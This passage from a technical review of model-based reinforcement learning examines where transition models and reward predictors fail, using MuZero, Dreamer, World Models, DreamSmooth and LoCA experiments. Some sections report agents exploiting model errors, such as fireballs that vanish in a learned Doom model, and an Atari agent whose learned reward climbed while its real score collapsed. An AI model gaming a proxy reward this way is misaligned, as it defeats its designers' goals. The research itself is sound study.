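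Replacing a part at test time tests something different from retraining the agent with the true part. The test-time swap shows whether the existing values and policy can use a correct model. Retraining changes the data from which the values and policy learn, which may make them better or worse. Sims and colleagues retrained their agents with the true dynamics, which also reduced to zero the penalty that had kept the agents away from uncertain predictions. When a swap removes a safeguard like this, the result combines the effects of the better part and the lost safeguard. One could separate these effects by using true next states while still computing the penalty from the learned model.

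An experimenter can test the reward predictor by replacing it with the environment's reward function and keeping the learned transition model. However, the model may predict an impossible state, such as a robot arm halfway inside a table, for which that function is undefined. The experimenter can move the arm to the nearest possible position, assign a low reward or end the rollout, but each choice affects how much of the failure is attributed to the reward predictor. Taking the reward from the state that the actions would really reach doesn't isolate the reward predictor, because it also replaces the transition model.

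Plans written by language models pose a related difficulty because the next state is undefined after an invalid move, such as a step through a wall. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) therefore examine a plan only up to its first invalid move and treat later errors as consequences of that move.

### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents rarely have separate networks for dynamics, reward and value, so experimenters have to separate these functions themselves. Kumar and Cohen have the model write its reasoning as a series of calls to named subroutines, one of which lists the moves allowed from a cell. A symbolic program finds the first faulty call and supplies the correct output, which they add to the prompt as an example. On an 8 × 8 grid with two rooms, the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that broke no rule rose from 40 to 89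 percent after 60 training problems, and all of those plans reached the goal. Access to the rules seems to have been the main weakness, although some corrections could also replace allowed moves that were merely inefficient.

Other work calculates Shapley values by adding and removing modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five modules around a language model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, tool use contributed 0.177 to the score on average, while the planning module contributed −0.029, with a 95 percent interval entirely below zero. On 100 grade-school math problems, the best combination, which used three modules, solved 43 percent, while all five together solved 24 percent. These numbers measure the harm done by the existing planning module relative to having none, whereas an oracle substitution measures how much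 a perfect planner would add.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the same average to planning, reasoning and action modules. On algebra problems, the values had correlations of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67 with another language model's ratings of the three modules. This agreement with a model's ratings is weaker evidence than a test on failures whose cause is already known.

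*SyncWorld* (2026) uses the true simulator as an oracle for its world model, which predicts videos of a robot's possible actions. A model that can interpret images and text ranks the videos, and the robot carries out the top-ranked action. Before testing the world model, the researchers replaced its videos with the simulator's. On the tasks Ketchup and Put Cream Cheese, the robot then did worse than when it followed its policy without any ranking. The ranking was the bottleneck on these tasks, so they could not show whether one world model was better than another.

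## When does the transition model fail?

The best-documented failures of transition models come from MuZero, which doesn't train its transition model to predict recorded next states. A model trained to predict them has a target that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, which is a good reason to expect it to stay accurate in new situations.

### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's dynamics function only by backpropagating errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies through the model's hidden states. Two screens that require the same predictions can therefore share a hidden state, which can leave out details such as background scenery.

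Christopher Grimm and coworkers formally defined value equivalence. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the one-step Bellman update is the expected value of r + γv(s′). A model is value-equivalent of order k, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions, if it gives the correct k-step update for every policy and function in those sets. As k goes to infinity, the definition no longer depends on v, and the model only has to give the correct value for every policy in Π. This is called *proper* value equivalence. If Π contains all deterministic policies, planning with such a model will find the best policy.

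A smaller Π does not guarantee this. In the five-cell corridor, suppose Π contains only the policy "always go right". A model that is correct about steps to the right is properly value-equivalent, whatever it predicts for steps to the left. It may predict that a step left from B leads straight to the exit. A planner in B assigns a value of 1 to going left and 0.9 to going right, so it steps left and lands in A. If the rest of the model is correct, the planner returns to B and steps left again, and it never reaches the exit.

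MuZero's loss has the same gap, because MuZero can compute it only for actions it has on record.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

He and colleagues measured how large this gap is in practice. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Training lasted 100,000, 1 million and 500,000 steps respectively, and they saved copies of each agent along the way. For a sequence of h actions, their error measure is

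|Σ γ^k r_{t+k} − Σ γ^k u_t^k|, with both sums running from k = 0 to h − 1,

where r stands for the true rewards and u for the rewards that the model predicts. The value network plays no part in it.

The first and easiest test used the agent's own behavior policy, which chooses actions by search and collects the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training unrolls the model for the same number of steps, so an unfamiliar horizon can't explain the growth. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

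They then ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in the other two environments, by how likely the behavior policy was to choose it. In all three environments and throughout training, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This effect seemed to grow later in training, possibly because the behavior policy becomes more deterministic, which leaves fewer alternatives in the data.

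No sensible agent would try many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the model on the same agent's policies from different points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own training step. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching more deeply with it won't help the agent find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

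The last test was the component swap mentioned earlier: tree search without the value network, using either the learned or the true model and either the policy prior or a uniform one. The learned model gave these results:

| Environment | Search with a uniform prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
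| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did not beat the prior alone |

Where guided search with the learned model improved on the policy prior, search with the true model improved on it much more. Except in Breakout, removing the prior also hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true one. This is likely because the learned model is more accurate for the actions the prior favors. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found smaller prediction errors in trajectories that the search simulated under the policy prior than in those under the uniform prior. The prior thus saves computation and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

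These results are strong evidence that MuZero's learned model fails on unlikely actions, but they don't separate errors in its transitions from errors in its rewards. The dynamics function returns both the next hidden state and the reward, the error measure combines the two, and swapping in the true model replaced both at once. The tests also started from states the agent had visited. Only the actions were off-distribution, so the results provide little evidence about how the model performs in unfamiliar states.

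Schrittwieser and colleagues found no comparable limit in Go. MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, the benefit of search leveled off at about 100 simulations, which they tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. The Go result shows that the model is reliable for moves a strong player would consider. This is consistent with He and colleagues' findings, because a policy prior guided all of the searches toward such moves.

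### Errors that more data does not remove

A value-equivalent model can also go wrong where data are plentiful. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) examines a family of losses that includes MuZero's. It finds that these losses are not *calibrated* for models that predict a distribution over next states, which means that such a model can minimize the loss without minimizing the error one cares about.

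Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The model predicts the good state with probability q. Training samples one imagined state and one real state and takes the squared difference between their values. The expected loss is

0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

The correct model, q = 0.6, has a loss of 0.48. A model that always predicts the good state has a loss of only 0.4, so training converges to that model, which overestimates the action's value. The loss is lower for overconfident models because it adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the error in their average. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss.

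The correction fixes the model, but a value function trained with the same loss is still biased. When the imagined and real states differ, the loss pulls the value of the imagined state toward the target for the real one, although the two share only a predecessor. This bias remains even if the true environment replaces the learned model. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temporal-difference learning for the value function.

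MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic and avoids both problems. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead even when the environment is random. He and colleagues found failures in deterministic environments, so those failures must have another cause.

In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except where transitions were almost deterministic. Calibration clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid control tasks but made less difference on tasks with a simulated dog. None of these experiments tested unfamiliar situations, but they are a reason to measure a model's error on familiar data before attributing the remaining error to distribution shift.

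### When a policy exploits the model

A planner or policy that maximizes predicted return tends toward behavior whose return the model overestimates, which is called *model exploitation*. In the classic case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game Doom in *World Models*. In their scenario, monsters throw fireballs and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100.

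Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a network to compress each frame into a short code. They trained a second network to predict the next code and whether the agent would die, then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this second network. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and could make a fireball vanish as it formed, although moving this way has no such effect in the real game.

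*World Models* gives two reasons why the controller could exploit the learned model. The controller visited states unlike those in the recordings of random play used to train the model, and the model was wrong there. The controller also received the model's hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The remedy was to raise the *temperature*, which makes the model's samples more random.

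| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers that had done best in the model. The first row makes exploitation look more important than it was, though, because at a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Even an unskilled controller would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because there the model was wrong only when the agent moved in certain ways. In both cases the mistake was in the transitions. The prediction of death, which replaces a reward predictor here, was correct for a room without fireballs.

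*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such an agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. Later methods try to limit the problem, and *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) lists some of them. MOPO penalizes imagined experience where the model is uncertain, and MOReL builds a deliberately pessimistic model. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and restricts the action sequences the planner may choose. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect, although its designers introduced it to guide the search.

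*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses both kinds of precaution to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft from recordings alone. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task. The policy imitates these, but the transition model doesn't learn from them, because a model trained on successes would predict success too often. Another loss term keeps the policy close to recorded human behavior while it trains on imagined experience. Training on imagined experience raised success rates in the real game above those of the policy trained only by imitation, so any remaining model errors did not cancel the benefit.

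### Adding an observation target

If MuZero's model generalizes poorly because it learns only from rewards, values and policies, training it to predict observations too should help. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* using Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. The layout and appearance change from level to level, but walls still block movement and coins still give rewards. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Scores range from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest).

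| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also telling true future frames from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own future codes | 0.64 |

To see what the extra targets changed, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images, without altering the states. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's states kept the character's exact position for the current frame but lost it five steps ahead. When MuZero was also trained to reconstruct images, its states still held the position five steps ahead. The position surely matters for reward in a chase game, so plain MuZero had lost information it needed. Rewards and values alone were too weak a training signal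 for it to learn all the dynamics that the task required.

The additional targets hardly helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more, so the benefit depended on varied data. But the experiment doesn't show that better transitions produced the whole gain. All of MuZero's predictions use the same hidden states, so an additional target can also improve the reward, value and policy predictions. The second row of the table shows how large such an effect can be, since that agent trained a model but never used it to plan.

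On Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs different tasks, image reconstruction brought no clear benefit. MuZero trained on 10 tasks without reconstruction succeeded in 26.5 percent of attempts at new tasks, compared with 25.0 percent with reconstruction. After 45 training tasks, the figures were 17.7 and 18.5 percent. The physics stays the same across tasks, but each new task has a new reward function. The old reward predictor and value estimate are therefore wrong for the new task, and a better transition model can't correct them. Anand and colleagues suspect that the transition model had weaknesses too. Its data came from attempts at the training tasks, and task-specific training may have led it to overemphasize features that mattered only for those tasks.

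### Video models in unseen scenes

Newer transition models learn from far more video. One of them, Dreamer 4, allows an unusually clean test of what carries over, because its designers could separate learning how a place looks from learning what actions do there. Hafner and colleagues split 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings into the ordinary Overworld and two other worlds, the Nether and the End, which have different blocks, textures and items. They trained the model on video from all three but included the player's key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld. They then gave it actions in the other two worlds and compared its predicted frames with the real ones.

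Dreamer 4 was trained on video of several Minecraft worlds, but with actions from only one. In the other worlds, its predictions scored 76 on a pixel-based measure of image quality and 80 on a structure-based one, where 0 is the score of a model trained without any actions and 100 is the score of one trained with all of them. Most of what it had learned about the effects of actions in one world therefore applied in the others. It didn't apply in worlds missing from the training video. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions from starting frames in the Nether. The successful predictions covered only 16 frames, less than a second of play.

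*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tests a transition model on a longer timescale. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would show for a given series of movements. The team edited photographs of familiar scenes to add a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, and ran a robot's policy in the predicted video for 8 seconds. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policy on the real robot. People judged success in the videos, so errors in a learned reward predictor could not affect the result.

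For the team's best policy, the video model correctly ranked the changes by how much they hurt performance, with new objects the most harmful and toys in the background the least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but over only a handful of conditions. The predicted rates were consistently too low, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere in the generated videos while the gripper was touching something else. The test is also less demanding for the transition model than for the policy, because the toys and objects were new to the policy, while Veo's huge collection of training videos probably included many like them.

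A model that underestimates success is still useful for comparing policies. Overestimating success is more dangerous, because a planner may exploit the error by choosing actions that succeed only in the model. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a real robot fails to pick up a piece of fruit, but the model, given the same starting image and movements, shows a successful grasp. *MiraBench* (2026) criticizes earlier work for judging such models by image quality instead of checking whether the video follows from the actions, especially actions that fail. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that its video model distinguishes failed from successful movements and follows action sequences it has not seen before. It supports the second claim with example videos, which are weaker evidence than a comparison across many trials.

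Video models generalize much less well when they have to generate footage of a task than when they only predict the result of given actions. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) had two video models generate footage of a robot carrying out unseen tasks, given only a starting image and an instruction. Another network inferred the movements from the footage, and a simulated robot carried them out. At most 0.4 percent of trials succeeded on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 57.0 percent when the movements came from recorded videos. But the video models had to determine what the robot should do as well as predict what would happen, so the failure can't be attributed to the transition model alone.

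### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding models predict the code of the next image without reconstructing the image. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced one such model, LeWM, the planner in the component swaps of You and colleagues. Its encoder and predictor train together from pixels. V-JEPA 2, a larger model of this type, had some success planning robot movements for tasks it had not trained on, after learning from a modest amount of robot data, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026).

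*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that connects a joint-embedding model's training error with the return its planner loses. The bound involves a trade-off in code size, since a small code can't represent everything that matters and a large one needs more data. In the paper's experiments, predicting codes was more robust than predicting the raw input when parts of the observations were unpredictable.

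*stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested current models of this kind under increasing shifts. Planning success dropped sharply for most of them even when the scene changed only slightly. The models could handle a few distracting objects, but success fell quickly as the number grew. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWM's prediction error rose with the size of the shift. Yet even under strong shifts, failed and successful plans had largely the same range of errors. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' bound, which limits the worst loss but doesn't imply that larger errors go with more failures.

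The paper concludes that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the prediction error itself, but it doesn't identify which part of the agent is responsible. A changed image first passes through the encoder, whose output is used both by the predictor and to compute the distance to the goal. Under a shift, the predictor's error can therefore rise while the plan fails because the distance is wrong. LeWM failed in the Two-Room maze because of a wrong distance even without a shift.

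## When does the reward predictor fail?

An agent can predict the next state correctly and still choose badly because it predicts the wrong reward there. Reward predictors can miss rare rewards in familiar situations, or misjudge real states unlike any in their training data and impossible states that only a flawed transition model produces. These failures need different remedies. For example, more varied experience helps with unfamiliar real states, but it can't include impossible ones.

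### Rare rewards in familiar situations

In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) examined DreamerV3's reward predictor on tasks with a few large rewards. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to push a block into a bin, push another block off the table and press a button. Each completed step earns 300 points, while other rewards typically range from 0 to 10. The predictor often missed the reward for the second step, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In a digging task, the predictor missed the rewards for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside it.

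Lee and colleagues suspect that squared error, the usual training loss, encourages the predictor to omit rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives when a block first touches the bin, but the camera doesn't show the exact moment. A predictor that places the reward one step late has an error of 1 at the correct step and 1 at the next, for a total of 2. If it predicts no reward, its total error is 1.

This argument ignores hedging. If the reward is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, a predictor can predict 0.2 for each, which gives the correct total and an expected squared error of 0.8. But hedging helps less as the timing becomes less certain, and with 20 possible steps it lowers the error only from 1 to 0.95. The choice of loss doesn't fully explain the difficulty either, because DreamerV3 uses a different loss by default, and reward prediction remained difficult when Lee and colleagues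 tried squared or absolute error instead. Absolute error clearly hurt performance. This makes sense because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not.

DreamSmooth addresses this problem by spreading each reward over neighboring steps before training while preserving the total. With equal weights over nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. A prediction that is one step late now has a total squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.111 for predicting zero at every step. Spreading rewards improved DreamerV3's performance on the robot arm task, the digging task and a task in which a robotic hand rotates a block.

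Two further experiments tested other explanations. Enlarging the reward predictor from 4 layers of 768 units to 6 layers of 1,280 units made almost no difference, so it wasn't simply too small. When about half of the training sequences contained a rare reward, the agent did better than before but learned more slowly than with DreamSmooth, so scarcity explains only part of the problem.

Smoothing makes rewards easier to predict, but it also moves part of each reward to earlier steps, which may make values easier to learn. In the version of DreamerV3 that Lee and colleagues used, the critic learned only from predicted rewards, so the value estimates also left out any reward the predictor missed. These experiments are good evidence that the agent's reward signal was a bottleneck, but unlike an oracle substitution, they don't show how much return a perfect reward predictor would have recovered.

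Better reward detection can make an agent perform worse. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the agent earns a reward the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements. With smoothing, the predictor detected rewards more reliably for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. Yet the agent's score fell when the smoothing used both past and future rewards. Lee and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, because the predictor had to anticipate rewards the agent had not yet earned. In a test of this explanation, the agent did best when the smoothing averaged only past rewards, worse when it averaged both, and worst when it averaged only future rewards. Counting only missed rewards would not have revealed this problem.

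### Does lower reward error mean a better agent?

Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, studied agents that learn a model and search for good actions at every step, without a policy or value estimate. Their scores therefore depended only on the model, its predicted rewards and the search. One of the five model designs predicted only rewards, and the other four also predicted images. The tests used seven simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

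When all five designs trained on the same stored data, those with lower reward error usually scored higher. The correlation between error and score was negative on five of the seven tasks, including −0.98 on a running task, but each correlation used only five models. On one of the two exceptions, every model scored above 900, so more accurate predictions could hardly improve the scores.

Reward error no longer predicted the score consistently when each agent collected its own data. Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained two of the designs at several sizes. On the running task, the score's correlation with image error was −0.96 for one design and −0.92 for the other, while its correlation with reward error was −0.09 and 0.17. On a walking task, the correlation with reward error was 0.94 for one design and −0.84 for the other. The researchers suggest that a model with accurate but pessimistic reward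 predictions can keep an agent among familiar rewards, so it never discovers better ones. A less accurate model may send the agent to new places, where it collects more useful data.

With the same stored data, the design that predicted only rewards scored 217 on the running task, compared with about 502 for the two best designs. This gap doesn't mean that rewards matter less than images. Predicting images can teach a model things it would learn very slowly from rewards alone, as in the Procgen experiments of Anand and colleagues.

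### Real states the predictor has not seen

Babaeizadeh and colleagues also tested how well reward predictions extend to states with higher rewards than those in the training data. For the running task, they trained only on low-reward states and included high-reward trajectories in the evaluation. The two designs that had scored about 502 when trained on the full dataset usually underestimated the reward in the unfamiliar states. Another design extrapolated better but had scored only 282 on the full dataset. Babaeizadeh and colleagues attribute that low score to excessive optimism.

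When a reward predictor overestimates the reward in an unfamiliar state, a planner seeks that state out. When it underestimates the reward, the planner has no reason to go there, so the error can go undetected. A wrong reward prediction doesn't always mean the reward predictor failed, however, because a model that predicts the wrong image or hidden state can also produce the wrong reward.

An Atari experiment from 2018 avoids this ambiguity. It used *reward modeling*, in which a network learns from a user's feedback what to reward and a separate agent learns to earn that reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the result from Ibarz and coworkers, who froze a fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They measured the agent's performance by both the reward model and the true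 game score.

As training continued, the model's predicted reward kept increasing while the game score collapsed. The agent was therefore still learning to earn the predicted reward. The frames came from the real game, so errors in a learned transition model could not have caused the failure. *World Models* describes a similar gap between imagined and real performance, but there the controller exploited errors in predicted transitions.

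The frozen reward model had learned from feedback on other agents' behavior, so the new agent could reach situations that feedback didn't cover. Training also favored any behavior the model overrated, much as a planner favors plans whose value it overestimates. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. A reward model could have a low average error on random unfamiliar frames and still fail badly when an agent is trained to maximize the predicted reward.

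Leike and colleagues recommend *online feedback*, which means continuing to train the reward model on the agent's current behavior. This adds new states to the training data and lets the user correct loopholes the agent finds. They cite successful uses of learned rewards in Atari games and simulated movement tasks, so the collapse is not inevitable. But with online feedback, the user can correct behavior only after it occurs. They also want reward models to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, both to lead it toward good outcomes and to keep it away from bad ones.

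### States that only a flawed model produces

A reward function can be correct in every real state and still mislead a planner. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 10 points for a hit, or 20 if the bullet strikes the target's center. The target explodes when hit, and the shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

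In one version of the game, the transition model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it in the previous image. For some pixels of an exploding target, this patch doesn't include the bullet, so the model draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. A reward function that checks for the correct shapes gives this explosion no reward, so the planner assigns no value to hitting targets.

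The rules of the game don't specify a reward for the malformed explosion. For planning, the best prediction is 20 points if the same actions would hit the center of the target in the real game. That prediction is specific to this transition model, because another model might generate the same image after a miss.

To turn this idea into a bound, Talvitie runs the same actions in the environment and in the model. Let s_t be the real state at step t and z_t the imagined one, and let r and r̂ be the true and predicted rewards. The average error in the value of a T-step rollout is at most

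Σ γ^{t−1} E|r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(z_t, a_t)|, with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

Talvitie calls this sum the *hallucinated reward error*. The bound follows from subtracting the predicted return from the true return step by step, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. It assumes a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that chooses actions independently of the state, such as a random policy. The second condition ensures that the same actions can run in the environment and the model even after their states differ.

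The bound has no separate term for errors in the predicted states. A more conventional bound adds the reward predictor's error on real states to

2M Σ γ^t · (probability that the model predicts the wrong next state), with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1,

where rewards lie between 0 and M. Talvitie proves that the hallucinated reward error is never larger than this conventional bound. Where the imagined and real states are the same, it equals the ordinary reward error. Where they differ, the two rewards can be at most M apart.

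For example, suppose M = 20 and γ = 0.9, and a model gets only the fourth state of a rollout wrong. In the real game, the agent earns 20 points in that state. Leaving aside the cost of the shot, the conventional bound adds 2 · 20 · 0.9³ ≈ 29.2 for the wrong state, whatever reward the predictor assigns to it. The hallucinated reward error is 14.6 if the predictor assigns 0 and zero if it assigns 20, so the predictor can compensate for the transition model's mistake.

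Talvitie's training method runs the same actions in the environment and in the model from a chosen starting point. It then trains the reward predictor to predict, from each imagined state, the reward from the corresponding real step. In Shooter, the predictor can learn that the malformed explosion is worth 20 points. MuZero's training is similar, since its reward predictions along an imagined sequence have to match the recorded rewards.

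Talvitie compared this method with the true reward function and with a reward predictor trained only on real states. In the results below, the transition model was also trained to predict the next real state from its own imagined states.

| Version of Shooter | True reward function | Predictor trained on real states | Predictor trained on imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate transition model possible | Slightly worse than with ordinary model training | Better than the true function | About as good as with ordinary model training |
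| Targets' centers move unpredictably for the model | Worst of the three | Better than the true function | Best of the three |
| Model sees too small a patch | Failed | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

The last row is the clearest evidence for the method. The transition model still could not draw the explosions correctly, but changing the reward predictor restored nearly all of the performance. Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials, so a few lucky runs probably don't explain the improvement.

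The predictor trained on real states did better than the true reward function because it happened to give some reward to malformed images that resembled real ones, though nothing in its training ensured this. This complicates oracle substitution, because replacing the predictor with the true reward function lowers the return, even though the true function makes no errors on real states. The fault is in the transition model, although changing the reward predictor can repair it.

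Shooter is a favorable test for the method because the reward predictor could represent the true reward function exactly, and the algorithm could restart the game from states that an optimal policy visits. A predictor trained this way also depends on the transition model it was trained with. If a designer later improves the transition model, the predictor will receive different images and may need retraining. Value estimates at imagined states can cause similar trouble, and bootstrapping also spreads their errors to real states.

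### Learning that one reward has changed

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures whether an agent can update its behavior after a reward changes in one place. It comes from *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which took the idea from neuroscience experiments on how humans and rodents learn. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues developed a simpler version in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

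The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the agent should go to T1 from most starting points. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave. To pass the test, it has to head for T2 from most places outside the zone, although it has no new experience there.

The old predictor is bound to be wrong at T1, so the useful test is whether the agent can correct the reward there without forgetting what it learned about T2. Wan and colleagues tested this on DreamerV2 with a simulated arm that reaches for two targets. DreamerV2 trains its model on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the buffer kept all the old data, the agent continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer after the change, the agent learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards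 everywhere else.

The second result is an off-distribution failure. The reward at T2 had not changed, but T2 no longer appeared in the training data, and training on T1 altered network weights that the predictions for T2 also used. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Wan and colleagues mapped only the reward predictions, so the transition model may also have become less accurate in the same areas.

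Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When a neighborhood of similar states is full, each new sample replaces the oldest one in that neighborhood. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1 and leaves the data about T2 in place. To decide which states are neighbors, they first train a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart.

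With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1, as expected if half of the relevant samples were out of date. With the new buffer, it predicted about 1 and reached a nearly optimal return. When a state leaves this buffer, its old reward no longer trains the reward predictor, but the images and actions can still train the transition model. DreamerV2 could represent the correct rewards, so the failure came from the data it kept. However, the tasks were small and easy to explore, only rewards changed, and the arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a target.

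### Reward targets and value targets

Unlike a value estimate, a reward predictor has an observed target that doesn't depend on the policy. This difference mattered in a simple grid version of LoCA, where Wan and colleagues gave two agents the same kind of table-based model of transitions and rewards. One agent used the model to update the values of randomly chosen states, while the other updated only its current state. Both reached the best policy before the task changed, but only the agent that updated random states adapted.

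The other agent's reward predictor could learn the new reward at T1 just as well, but the agent never used it to update its value estimates for distant states, so those estimates failed. Wan and colleagues believe a similar limitation partly explains why MuZero failed the original LoCA test, because MuZero computes value targets only for states it has visited.

A reward prediction is independent of the policy only if it covers a single step. A third agent in the same experiment predicted the total reward over two steps from the current state and first action. The agent's policy chose the second action, so the prediction depended partly on the policy. Outside the zone, the prediction still reflected what the old policy would do, and this agent also failed to adapt.

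An observed target helps the reward predictor less when rewards leave out distinctions that matter later. Suppose the exit in the five-cell corridor is always behind a green door. A reward predictor can learn that reaching the exit earns a reward, or that going through a green door does, and both rules fit the data. If a new corridor has a green door at the dead end and a red one at the exit, the predictor may assign the reward to the wrong end. A model trained to predict images has to represent both the color and the position of the door because both appear in its targets, while a reward predictor can fit its targets without distinguishing them.

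A value estimate learned from an incorrect reward predictor will reproduce its errors. The agent can use a correct reward predictor to recompute wrong values if its transition model is good enough. Leike and colleagues similarly consider distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes restore a policy as long as the reward model still works. Repairing the reward model requires new rewards or feedback from the situations it gets wrong.

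## Does a perfect model rescue the agent?

If a poor transition model is holding an agent back, replacing it with the true dynamics should raise the agent's return a great deal. Hamrick and colleagues made this swap in MuZero on seven tasks, and in most of them the return barely changed. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three simulated control tasks called Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. They also trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go but did not make the swap there.

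### How much search adds at test time

At test time, MuZero uses its model only for search, so a better model can help only as much as search matters. To measure how much search matters, Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes but not others. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
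|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these, but no search at test time | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and search at test time | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, when it produced better targets and more useful data. By the end of training, the policy prior had gained most of the benefit and played almost as well alone as the full agent. The clear exceptions were Acrobot and Go, where the agent scored 33 and 56 without search at test time. Against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, the agent won 72 percent of games with search and 40 percent without it.

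### Giving MuZero the simulator

The agents had trained with 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban and 50 in the other five tasks. Hamrick and colleagues tested them with up to 625 simulations, first with the learned model and then with the simulator. With the learned model, the full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than an agent that didn't search. But at 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the agents' usual score, possibly because longer imagined paths accumulate more model error.

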